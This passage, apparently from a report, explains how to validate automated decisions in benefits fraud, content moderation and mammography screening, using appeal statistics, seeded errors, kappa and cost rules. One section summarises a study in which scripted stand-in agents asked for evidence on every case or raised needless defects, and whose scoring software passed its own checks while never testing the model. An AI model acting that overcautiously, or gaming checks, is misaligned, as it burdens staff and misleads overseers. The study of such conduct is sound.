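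Unlike in the blind review recommended for Ben, the Dutch officials knew from the start that the model had rated an application as risky, according to Amnesty, but they never learned why. Knowing the rating invites suspicion, and without the reasons the officials could not test that suspicion. An official who had seen "not a Dutch citizen" among the reasons could have asked what that had to do with childcare.

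The model was only one cause of the harm. The authority read the law harshly and demanded the return of whole years' benefits over small errors, and its investigators targeted all parents who used certain childcare agencies. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. A validator who checked only the model's accuracy would have missed much of the harm, because a correctly detected error of €100 could still lead to a demand for €10,000.

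### Models the buyer cannot inspect

Many banks, insurers and agencies buy their scores from companies that keep the formula secret, as SCHUFA does. SR 11-7 still called for banks to validate their use of models they bought. SR 26-2 keeps this principle but notes that a supplier may withhold the code, the data or the method.

A buyer can learn a good deal about a model without seeing how it works inside. The OCC suggested relying more heavily on sensitivity analysis and on comparison with other models. The insurer could send a fraud-scoring company 1,000 old claims, withholding their known outcomes, and then compare the scores with those outcomes. The supplier should not have already used these claims to build the model, because then high accuracy would prove little. The insurer could also send pairs of invented claims that differ only in the customer's postcode. If the score jumps from 40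 to 85 within a pair, the postcode is strongly affecting the score.

These tests show only how the model handles the cases the insurer sent. If none were houseboat claims, for example, the tests won't reveal a fault that affects only those claims. The buyer should therefore also ask the supplier what data it used, what limits it knows of and how it tests new versions. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank to have enough documentation to validate its use of the model, so a British bank that can't get it has grounds to refuse the purchase.

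Suppliers also change their models, so an insurer that validated version 3 may unknowingly be receiving scores from version 4. The insurer can easily check by sending the same 500 test claims every month, since their scores should stay the same unless the supplier has changed something. The contract should require notice of changes and let the insurer keep using the old version until it has tested the new one. SR 11-7 also advised banks to plan for a supplier withdrawing its model or going out of business.

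After the Horizon scandal, no buyer should treat test results from a supplier, or from a consultant the supplier pays, as independent validation. Those results are useful evidence, but they come from the side that generates the decisions.

### What AI agents add to validation

Companies are now building AI agents to do some of the validators' work, such as reading developers' documents, running tests and drafting findings. SR 26-2 may cover the models that these agents examine, but it does not cover the agents themselves, so each bank has to decide how to control them. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) argues that the usual way of testing such agents overstates their contribution. A bank that introduces an agent often digitises its records and automates its standard tests at the same time. If it then compares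 the result with the old manual process, it credits the agent with improvements that the automation alone would have achieved.

The proposed solution is to build the automated workflow without any AI first, then add one agent task and count only the faults it finds that the workflow had not already reported. To test this scoring method, Ahmadi Achachlouei made six versions of an artificial credit model, with five faults among them. Standard tests found three. One of the two they missed was in a back-test, where the developer had written that the predictions were acceptable even though one group of borrowers had 45 defaults against an expected 20.

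The test used five simple scripts, each with different habits, in place of real agents. One found every fault. Another repeated what the standard tests had reported, a third asked for more evidence on every case, a fourth treated harmless differences as defects, and a fifth accepted whatever the developers had written. By the usual measure, the four flawed scripts each found three of the five faults. When Ahmadi Achachlouei counted only faults the standard tests had missed, all four scored zero out of two. The method also penalised the over-cautious script for 12 unnecessary actions, and the script that trusted the developers for accepting all three false statements.

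If an agent finds something that a fixed test could catch, the bank should add that test to its workflow and credit the agent once for the discovery. A simple program can compare 45 with 20 every month at almost no cost, so the bank would have no reason to keep paying an agent to do it. After this change, the score of the script that only repeated test results rose from three faults to four on the usual measure, although nobody had improved the script.

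An agent also has to save enough staff time to pay for itself. With $100,000 in fixed costs, $100 in running costs per validation and staff who cost $150 an hour, it must save more than 67 hours per validation if the bank does ten validations, or more than 14 hours if it does fifty. Those savings must be calculated after subtracting the time people spend checking and correcting the agent's work.

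The experiment tests a way of scoring agents, using scripts whose behaviour the author designed. It is still unknown whether a real agent would find faults that standard tests miss. Earlier versions of the scoring software had nine defects but passed all their own checks. Because of one defect, the program meant to compare two models never ran the one under test, so every comparison passed. The author found these defects in AI-assisted reviews, and no outside party has audited the software.

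Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a pilot in which two human validators would score 24 pieces of an agent's work without knowing whether an agent had contributed. Under the proposal, agents could not skip a required test, close a finding or approve a model, whatever the pilot's results.

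## Validating content moderation decisions

Content moderation means deciding which posts to remove, hide or leave up. *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, Verfassungsblog, 2024) cites three months in which YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments. Large platforms leave most of these decisions to classifiers, programs that score how likely a post is to break a particular rule. A bank can check its lending decisions against which borrowers later defaulted, but a platform has no such outcome to check against, because whether a post broke the rules depends on how somebody reads the post and the rules.

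### One post, six steps

Suppose a photographer posts a nude portrait with the nipples blurred, as the platform's rules require. The platform automatically removes everything its nudity classifier scores above 0.90. The portrait scores 0.93, so the platform removes it within seconds. The photographer receives a notice, appeals to the platform, loses, and takes the dispute to an outside body. Once a year, an auditor examines how the platform handles such cases.

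| Step | Generator | Validator | Where one party may do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flag | The platform's model | Nobody yet | The policy team writes the rule and also decides which old posts the model learns from |
| Removal or human review | The model | A moderator, if anyone looks | The moderator's employer may have labelled the model's training data |
| Notice | The platform | The author, who can compare the stated reason with her photo | The model that removed the post may also write the reason |
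| Internal appeal | The platform | A moderator, perhaps helped by a model | The same moderator, contractor or model may hear the appeal |
| Outside dispute body | The platform | The body's own reviewers | The people are separate, but they often need the platform to send them the post |
| Yearly audit | The platform's whole system | An audit firm | The firm is separate, but the platform hires and pays it |

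When removal is automatic, nobody validates the decision unless the photographer appeals, so the notice matters. She knows she blurred the photo and can spot the mistake if the notice includes the rule she supposedly broke.

The policy team's influence is easy to overlook. If its guidance omits the exception for photos with blurred nipples, the people who label training posts will mark those photos as violations, the classifier will learn to remove them, and the moderators who hear appeals will agree with the classifier. The labelers and moderators are different people, but they follow the same faulty guidance. An outside reviewer who starts from the published rule can notice the exception.

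Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a dispute that a photographer in Czechia brought in December 2025, after Facebook removed an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred. The Centre, a dispute body based in Dublin, found that the photo complied with the rules and recommended restoring it for adults only. Facebook's owner, Meta, did so in March 2026.

### What appeals reveal about a million posts

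Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. The classifier catches 9,000 of the bad posts (90%) and wrongly flags 9,900 of the other 990,000 (1%). If the platform removes all 18,900 flagged posts, more than half of the removals are mistakes. The classifier is still right about 98.9% of all posts, because most posts are harmless and it leaves nearly all of them alone.

If users appeal 5% of the platform's wrongful removals, it receives 495 justified appeals. Even if its reviewers decide every one correctly, the other 9,405 mistakes go undetected. If the platform counted every removal it had not reversed as correct, it would report that 97.4% of its removals were right, when the true figure is 47.6%.

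According to Social Media Today, TikTok says that its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". TikTok may have had people recheck a random sample, which would be a sound method. Before relying on the 97.6% figure, a regulator should find out who confirmed the decisions and whether they checked removals that nobody had appealed.

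The classifier also missed 1,000 posts that broke the rules. The people who wrote them won't appeal, because the mistake benefits them. An appeal happens only if someone else reports the post, the platform rejects the report, and that person challenges the rejection. Suppose readers report 200 of the posts, the platform removes 100 and wrongly rejects the reports on the other 100, and readers appeal 5% of those rejections. The appeals reveal five more bad posts, and 895 stay up. A platform that judges itself by appeals will therefore learn much more about posts it should have kept than about posts it should have removed, and may loosen its rules in response.

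### Rules on who may hear an appeal

The Santa Clara Principles are a voluntary code on content moderation that human rights groups and academics launched in 2018 and revised after a consultation in 2020 and 2021. Twelve major companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, have endorsed them. The revised code calls for a person or panel "not involved in the initial decision" to review each appeal. Reviewers should know the language and cultural context of the post, and users should be able to submit new information. The right of appeal also covers decisions to keep a post that somebody has flagged.

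European law requires less separation inside the platform. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reprints, gives users, including people who reported a post, at least six months to appeal free of charge. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide appeals under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". It does not require a different reviewer, so returning the portrait to the moderator who removed it would not by itself breach Article 20(6), though it might breach the separate duty to handle complaints diligently.

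Griffin and Stallman go further and argue that Article 20(6) does not require a person to review every appeal. They rely partly on a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, which makes complaint systems "subject to human review" without mentioning individual complaints. On this reading, staff could supervise an automated appeals system by checking samples of its decisions. The wording of Article 20(6) gives some support to the opposite view, because it refers to the decisions that platforms send to complainants, each of which concerns a particular post. It is therefore safer for a platform to have a person decide each appeal.

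The reviewer also needs information that the first moderator didn't have. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). EUbusiness reported that their appeal systems did not appear to let users explain themselves or supply evidence. If the photographer can't point out the blurring, a new moderator sees only what the first one saw. Meta had the right to respond to the preliminary finding.

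### Outside bodies and the people who pay them

Under Article 21 of the DSA, users can take a dispute to any outside body that a national regulator has certified. *Article 21 Out of Court Dispute Settlement* (2024), guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, quotes a recital that lets users choose between the platform's own appeal system, an outside body and a court. The body must be financially independent of platforms and users, and may not tie its members' pay to case outcomes. The platform pays all the body's fees if the user wins, and the user normally owes the platform nothing if the platform wins. The fees the body charges the platform may not exceed the body's own costs.

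Letting the user choose the review body avoids the main fault of Gujarat's old pollution audits, in which each plant chose its own auditor. But a body that often sides with users may attract more cases, which gives it an incentive to favor them. Flat pay for members and fees limited to costs reduce this incentive but don't fully remove it, since a body with no cases has no work for its staff. Random assignment, the solution used in the Gujarat experiment, would be a stronger safeguard, but users could no longer pick a body that knows their language.

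The grant that established Appeals Centre Europe came from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out of court dispute settlements*. This funding also deserves scrutiny because Meta created and funded the Board. The Centre was set up as an independent entity, however, and its figures give no sign that it protects Meta. When it reviewed decisions to leave a reported post up, it overturned 71% of Instagram's and 63% of TikTok's.

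An outside body's main weakness is that platforms must engage with it in good faith but need not follow its decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares several of these bodies' reports. User Rights, a German body, found that TikTok's final handling of a post matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, compared with only about 13% for Meta's platforms. Eder, Russo and colleagues work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in platforms cooperating more.

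Meta's Oversight Board has more authority over far fewer posts. It began work in 2020 and reviews selected appeals, and its rulings on individual posts bind Meta but its wider recommendations do not, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. The recommendations bring it closer to system validation. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists more than 300 since January 2021 and says Meta has implemented or made progress on 74% of them. The Board requires Meta to prove that it has carried out a recommendation, which helps prevent the company from marking its own work as done. Meta had answered 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

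### The yearly audit

Article 37, as Prighter reprints it, requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or charge a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the platform has a month to set out how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations, and must justify any it rejects.

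These rules resemble those for financial auditors, and they let the platform choose its auditor. The EU's detailed audit rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), define the auditor as an organisation that the audited company has contracted. A strict auditor could therefore lose the client at the next appointment.

The *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026) by KPMG, itself an audit firm, found that audit outcomes were steadily improving, while content moderation remained a difficult area. Better outcomes may reflect better compliance or, where platforms choose their own auditors, more lenient auditing. Article 37 audits also test whether a platform meets its legal duties, not whether its classifiers are right. A platform could run a prompt, well-documented appeals system and still remove more harmless posts than harmful ones.

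### Why overturn rates range from 30% to 88%

Estimates of how often platforms are wrong vary widely. Over two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Outside bodies report much higher rates.

| Source | Cases counted | Share overturned |
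|---|---|---|
| European Commission, two years to February 2026 | 165 million internal appeals | 30% |
| European Commission, first half of 2025 | Closed cases among 1,800 disputes before outside bodies | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 decisions after seeing the post | 59% |
| The same, including default decisions | 10,285 decisions | 88% |
| User Rights in 2025, from Eder and colleagues | Cases with a substantive legal review | 72.1% |
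| The same body | All concluded cases | 84.4% |

The gap between 59% and 88% comes entirely from default decisions. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may rule for the user without seeing it. It did so 7,378 times, mostly in disputes over suspended accounts. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The 88% is calculated from the Centre's totals, and the Centre rightly presents 59% as its main figure.

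Under a default rule, a platform that doesn't respond loses the case. This is fairer than MiDAS's practice of treating a claimant's silence as proof of fraud, because the platform holds the evidence, but a default doesn't show whether the suspension was right. The Centre could review fewer than 150 account suspensions, and it overturned only 35% of them. Platforms decided which content to send, so that rate may not hold for the suspensions it couldn't review. In the Centre's first report, which covered about 1,500 decisions, defaults made up roughly two-thirds of the decisions against platforms, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Their share rose to 81% in the latest year.

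The overturn rate depends just as much on who appeals. In the million-post example, if 5% of the people whose posts were rightly removed also appeal, the platform receives 495 justified appeals and 450 unjustified ones, and perfect reviewers overturn 52%. If only 1% of them appeal, there are 90 unjustified appeals and the overturn rate rises to 85%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A platform therefore can't tell from its overturn rate how many of its decisions are wrong unless the reviewed cases are a random sample.

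The platforms' 30% may be lower because internal appeals take little effort, so more people with weak cases file them. Platforms may also judge their own decisions too leniently. Nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes without a sample of cases that both a platform and an outside body have judged.

Organisations that choose their cases carefully raise the overturn rate. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63% of platforms' decisions to leave reported posts up, but three civil society groups brought about half of the cases in which it reviewed such a post. These groups specialise in fighting hate speech and probably know which posts plainly break the rules. One of them, digiQ, brought mostly Slovak posts and won 84% of the cases in which the Centre saw the post. These results show that platforms missed a good deal of Slovak hate speech, but they don't measure what share was missed.

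The Oversight Board selects its cases even more narrowly. Its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page describes "summary" decisions, which concern posts where Meta reversed its decision after the Board chose the case. The original decision in such a case was almost certainly wrong, or Meta would have defended it. An overturn rate that includes summary decisions will therefore be high however well Meta handles ordinary posts. A similar problem affects outside bodies when platforms concede before a ruling, as they did in 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed.

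Platforms can also change their overturn rate by deciding which appeals are valid. Automattic's *Report Appeals* covers challenges to decisions about earlier reports on Tumblr, its blogging service. In the first half of 2025, Tumblr approved none of these appeals, rejected two and classified 159 as invalid. Its overturn rate is zero with or without the invalid appeals, but a platform that reversed one decision out of three valid appeals could report 33% if it excluded the 159 invalid ones, or less than 1% if it included them. An outside validator should check a sample of the appeals that the platform calls invalid.

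Overturn rates are more informative when the same body reviews both removals and decisions to leave posts up. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65 of 100 removals under platforms' rules on restricted goods, such as drugs and weapons, and none of 19 decisions to leave such posts up. For hate speech, it overturned 35 of 77 removals and 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave posts up. This suggests that platforms are too strict about restricted goods and too lenient about hate speech. The cases are not a random sample, and only 19 involved restricted goods posts that were left up, but a platform could test this by drawing its own random sample of decisions under each rule.

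### Language models as moderators and as second reviewers

An ordinary classifier learns a rule from thousands of labelled posts. A language model can instead read the written rule alongside a post and give a verdict with reasons, so the policy team can change the rule without collecting new examples. In early 2024, Griffin and Stallman wrote that major platforms were increasingly using advanced AI tools for moderation that would once have needed people.

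Staff numbers fit this trend. TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) from the trade blog Shopifreaks. That was 64 more than in the previous half-year. These figures alone don't show whether TikTok replaced the roughly 2,600 moderators with language models, older classifiers or a lighter standard of review.

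A platform could also use a language model to check the classifier's flags. This might work well for the portrait. The classifier may have learned only that large areas of bare skin usually mean a violation, while a language model that can read images could compare the photo with the written exception for blurring. But if the policy team left the exception out of the model's instructions, the second check would repeat the mistake and add a fluent explanation for removing the photo.

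Suppose the language model would wrongly flag 4% of acceptable posts. If its mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, it would approve only 396 of the 9,900 wrong removals. At a correlation of 0.1 it would approve about 2,330, and at 0.3 about 6,190. Even a weak correlation makes validation much less effective because the classifier's mistakes are rare.

Existing evidence suggests that the two models' errors will overlap somewhat. In Kohli's panel and in *The Future of Facts*, language models often made the same mistakes, but those tests used sentence pairs and factual claims, and compared only language models. A nudity classifier built by a different method may share fewer mistakes with a language model, or many if the same contractor's labels shaped both. A platform can find out only by having people judge a random sample of posts and comparing both models' errors.

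Until a platform has done that, it should use a language model to choose which decisions people review, not to confirm removals by itself. The model should see the post and the rule but not the classifier's score. When the model and the classifier disagree, a person decides. When they agree, a person still checks a random sample, because mistakes that both make would otherwise go unnoticed. In the EU, using a language model to decide appeals without human supervision would also violate Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act.

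### Whether people can review so many posts

The main objection to separate human review is that there are too few people to review so many decisions. Facebook alone had about 15,000 moderators when Griffin and Stallman wrote, and quotas left those moderators little time to think about individual posts. Griffin and Stallman expect that moderators given every contested decision would approve more automated decisions without much thought, as the Cigna doctors apparently did. They also point out that moderation is badly paid, that platforms outsource most of it to poorer countries, and that looking at disturbing posts all day harms moderators. The DSA does almost nothing to protect these workers.

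This objection rules out having a person review every removal, but it is weaker against having one review every appeal. At three minutes each, the 165 million EU appeals would take about 4.1 million hours a year, or roughly 2,600 people working 1,600 hours each. That total covers every platform in the Commission's count, and TikTok alone employs more EU moderators. Reviewers would need more than three minutes for a long video or an obscure political joke, and more people would appeal if platforms made it easier, but these companies could afford a workforce several times larger.

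Delay is a more serious problem for outside bodies. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, so a post about Sunday's election would be restored too late to inform voters. The Santa Clara Principles suggest faster appeals for political posts during elections, and a platform could restore such a post behind a warning while it considers the appeal. It should not restore a threat of violence this way, because two days of visibility might get somebody hurt.

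Some harm to reviewers is unavoidable, because someone has to watch a video of an assault to decide whether it is news footage or celebrates violence. But many appeals concern ordinary posts like the portrait. The platform can keep disturbing images blurred and in greyscale until the reviewer needs the detail, limit the hours anyone spends on violent material, and pay for fewer, better-trained reviewers, as Griffin and Stallman recommend.

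Griffin and Stallman would have policy experts examine representative samples of decisions in depth and use their findings to correct the classifier. They would also let most people who lose a whole account speak to a human. Their approach suits system validation. If experts check 1,000 of the 18,900 removals at random, they will find about 524 mistakes in 50 hours of work, and their estimate of the error rate will probably be within three percentage points of the true rate. But sampling will restore the photographer's portrait only if it happens to be in the sample. A platform needs both sampling, to measure how often it is wrong, and individual appeals, to correct particular mistakes.

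Missed violations are harder to sample. In the example, the platform left up 981,100 posts and only 1,000 of them break the rules, so experts checking posts at random would find about one violation per thousand. The platform can save time by sampling more heavily from posts that scored just below the removal threshold. If 20,000 posts scored between 0.70 and 0.90 and 600 of them break the rules, a random sample of 1,000 of these posts will include about 30 violations. The experts should still check some lower-scoring posts, because the other 400 missed violations are among them and the classifier's scores don't show which posts they are.

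## Testing whether the separation works and whether it is worth its cost

An organisation that has appointed a validator and written a procedure still doesn't know whether the validator catches mistakes. It most likely has the overturn rate, which is the share of reviewed classifications that the validator reverses. This rate takes almost no effort to collect because the case software already records every reversal, but it depends on the generator as much as on the validator.

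Three benefits agencies could all report an overturn rate of 5% because each one's validator reviewed 1,000 fraud findings and overturned 50, even if the validators differed in accuracy. In the first agency, 50 findings were wrong and the validator caught them all. In the second, 200 were wrong and the validator missed 150. In the third, every finding was right, and the validator mistakenly cleared 50 people who had committed fraud.

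Let e be the share of findings that are wrong, d the share of wrong findings that the validator catches, and f the share of right findings that the validator wrongly reverses. The overturn rate is e·d + (1 − e)·f, so it isn't enough to determine all three values. A rate near zero can mean excellent findings or a validator who approves everything. A high rate can mean a poor generator, an overly strict validator, or an agency that sends its validator only the most unusual cases. Changes in the rate are also ambiguous. It might fall from 8% to 2% because the model improved, or because the validators' workload doubled and left them no time to read.

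When reviewers see only appealed cases, the rate also depends on who appeals, in health insurance as in content moderation. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the American health policy research organisation KFF, covers private insurance plans for older and disabled people. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. The insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all refusals. That is also the share that were wrong if every unappealed refusal was right, but the share rises to about 81% if unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones.

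Comparing insurers by overturn rate doesn't help much either. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives newer overturn rates of 67% for plans for older people, 47% for plans for people on low incomes and 43% for plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces. The marketplace plans have the lowest overturn rate but refuse the largest share of requests, 18% compared with 12% for the plans for older people. The published totals don't show which treatments the insurers refused, so the three groups may be deciding quite different cases.

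### Seeded errors

To measure d, the tester has to know in advance which findings are wrong. One way is to use seeded errors, which are known wrong classifications placed among real cases to see whether the validator catches them. For Ben, the tester could pick 50 closed claims in which payroll records later proved the claimant honest, return each file to its state on the day of the accusation, and mix them into his work over three months. Ben should know that the agency does this, but not which files are seeded. The software must block every letter and deduction on those files, or the same people will be falsely accused a second time.

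If Ben catches 35 of the 50, his catch rate is 70%. Another 50 seeds would have given a different figure, so the tester should also report a 95% interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true rate about 19 times in 20. Here it is about 56% to 81%. With 200 seeds and 140 catches, it would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

The total can hide a serious weakness. Ben may have caught all 20 seeds with an arithmetic mistake but only 15 of the 30 in which the claimant had misunderstood a form. The tester should therefore plant several kinds of error and report the results for each kind separately.

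The catch rate for seeded errors probably overstates the catch rate for real ones, because the tester can seed only mistakes that somebody eventually discovered, and undiscovered ones may be harder to see. The tester should also seed some findings known to be right, since a validator who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. The share of these correct findings that Ben reverses is an estimate of f.

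### Random re-checks and the rule of three

Seeds measure the validator's performance, but not how many mistakes remain after validation. To estimate that, the tester has someone reinvestigate a random sample of the findings Ben has confirmed, using fresh evidence. The engineering colleges in Gujarat similarly repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings.

Suppose the investigator re-checks a random sample of 300 confirmed findings and all of them are right. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare errors. If 1% of confirmed findings were wrong, the chance that all 300 would be right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With a higher error rate, finding no errors would be even less likely. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

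When n random cases contain no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3/n, as long as n is more than 30. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. If a sample of 60 findings contains no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 5%. Even a limit of 1% allows 200 errors in 20,000 cases.

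The rule assumes that the re-check would have found any error in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers studying the harms of medical treatments, advises asking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the investigator notices only half of the mistakes, finding none in 300 findings puts the limit at 2% instead of 1%. If she reads only the averaged wage figures that Ben read, she may find no errors however many there are.

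### Agreement beyond chance

Often nobody can establish the truth at reasonable cost, particularly about a claimant's intent. The tester can then have a second reviewer judge the same cases and measure how closely the two agree. The simple percentage of agreement is misleading, because two reviewers who both confirm most findings will agree most of the time even if neither reads the file.

Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Let pₒ be the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept to their usual rate of confirming but picked the cases at random. Then

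κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example Ben and a second reviewer, Carla, separately judge 200 fraud findings:

| | Carla confirms | Carla rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben confirms | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| Ben rejects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of the 200, so pₒ is 0.85. Ben confirms 85% of findings and Carla 80%, so by chance they would both confirm 68% (0.85 × 0.80) and both reject 3% (0.15 × 0.20). That makes pₑ 0.71, and kappa is 0.14/0.29, or about 0.48. If Ben had confirmed all 200 without opening a file, he would still have agreed with Carla 80% of the time, but kappa would have been 0.

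A kappa of 0.48 counts as "moderate" on Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale. McHugh, in a guide to the statistic for medical researchers, considers that scale too generous and would place little confidence in anything below 0.60. The estimate for Ben and Carla is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.65 by the formula in the same guide.

Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on nearly everything, if one answer is rare. McHugh cites a comparison of people and machines checking laboratory samples for faults, where agreement was 94.2% but kappa was only 0.555. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays closer to the raw percentage. This makes AC1 worse at catching a validator who approves everything.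 In the example with Ben, it barely distinguishes the real Ben (0.79) from the Ben who never opened a file (0.76). Kappa, with the table printed beside it, is the better choice for a tester worried about rubber-stamping.

No measure of agreement shows that the reviewers are right. McHugh reads the percentage of agreement as the percentage of correct data, but this holds only if two people never make the same mistake. The reviewers also have to judge separately. *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005) lists non-independent ratings among the factors that can influence kappa, so the tester should compare the answers Ben and Carla locked before they saw the score.

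### Who should run the tests

Ben shouldn't choose his own seeds, because he would recognise them, or pick which of his findings are re-checked, because he could leave out the ones he had rushed. Letting him test himself would repeat the problem that the agency appointed him to solve. The fraud director also has a stake in the result, because a high catch rate makes her department look safe. Anna's team shouldn't choose the seeds either, because they could make Ben look careless by planting errors that nobody could find.

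The agency's internal auditors, another agency or a university could run the tests, provided that they keep the list of seeds to themselves and report to the board. Checking the testers does not require an endless chain of further testers, because a tester's work is much easier to check than a validator's. Once a round is over, the tester can hand over the seeds, the sampling method and the results, and anyone with access can repeat the calculations.

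### When a review pays for itself

Reviews take staff time and sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. On average a review is worth its cost when

e·d·L > c + (1 − e)·f·M

Here L is the loss from each uncaught wrong classification, c is the cost of one review, and M is the loss from each correct answer that the validator reverses. The left side is the loss an average review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the loss from the mistakes it adds.

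Suppose 5% of an American benefits agency's fraud findings are wrong, and each wrong finding costs $2,000 if it stands. A review takes about 25 minutes, which costs $15 at $36 an hour. The validator wrongly reverses 2% of correct findings, at a loss of $500 each.

| | Catches 70% of errors | Catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented (e·d·L) | $70.00 | $20.00 |
| Cost of the review (c) | $15.00 | $15.00 |
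| Loss from wrong reversals ((1 − e)·f·M) | $9.50 | $9.50 |
| Net result per case | gain of $45.50 | loss of $4.50 |

The two validators cost the same to employ, and only a test such as seeding could distinguish them. The review breaks even at a catch rate of 24.5%. The interval for Ben's catch rate, 56% to 81%, is well above that, so the agency doesn't need a more precise estimate before deciding to keep him.

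The hard part is deciding whose losses to count. When an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a $350 blood test, it saves $350 at the patient's expense. An insurer that counted only its own money would conclude that reviewing refusals never pays. The loss figure, L, should include the patient's bill, the weeks of worry and the rent that a claimant couldn't pay. Someone outside the fraud department should set it.

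The rule also relies on averages, which are a poor guide to rare disasters. A check on Leeson's requests for cash might have cost Barings money for years before it prevented anything. The rule does not count the extra care that people may take when they expect a check, and it does not override a law that requires a review. It is most useful for deciding how to spread a limited budget over many similar cases.

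### Graded review and the Swedish mammography trial

The risk of error is rarely the same for every finding. Suppose 800 of the agency's 1,000 findings are straightforward and 1% of them are wrong, while the other 200 are complicated and 21% are wrong. The overall error rate is still 5%. With a catch rate of 70%, reviewing all 1,000 findings yields a net gain of $45,500, but reviewing a straightforward finding loses $10.90 on average, while reviewing a complicated one gains $271.10. Reviewing only the complicated findings therefore yields a larger net gain, $54,220, with a fifth as many reviews.

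Swedish researchers tested a graded scheme of this kind on breast cancer screening in a randomised trial called MASAI. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a scheme in which an AI system first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

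In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. Radiologists still found more cancers in the AI group, 338 compared with 262, without recalling significantly more healthy women.

Those results didn't show how many cancers the radiologists had missed. The researchers had to wait two years for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final count:

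| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that the scheme would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than under double reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the scheme narrowly passed. The trial is good evidence that graded review was not much worse at preventing missed cancers, but it doesn't establish that graded review was better. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) claims more than that, since the difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers could easily be chance.

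The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help show how many fall into each category.

MASAI tested the grading and the marks on the images together, so it can't show what the grading would achieve alone. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested replacing one of the two radiologists with AI and found that detection was no worse. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, averages the results of these trials and a Korean study but advises against using the average, because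 the three studies addressed different questions.

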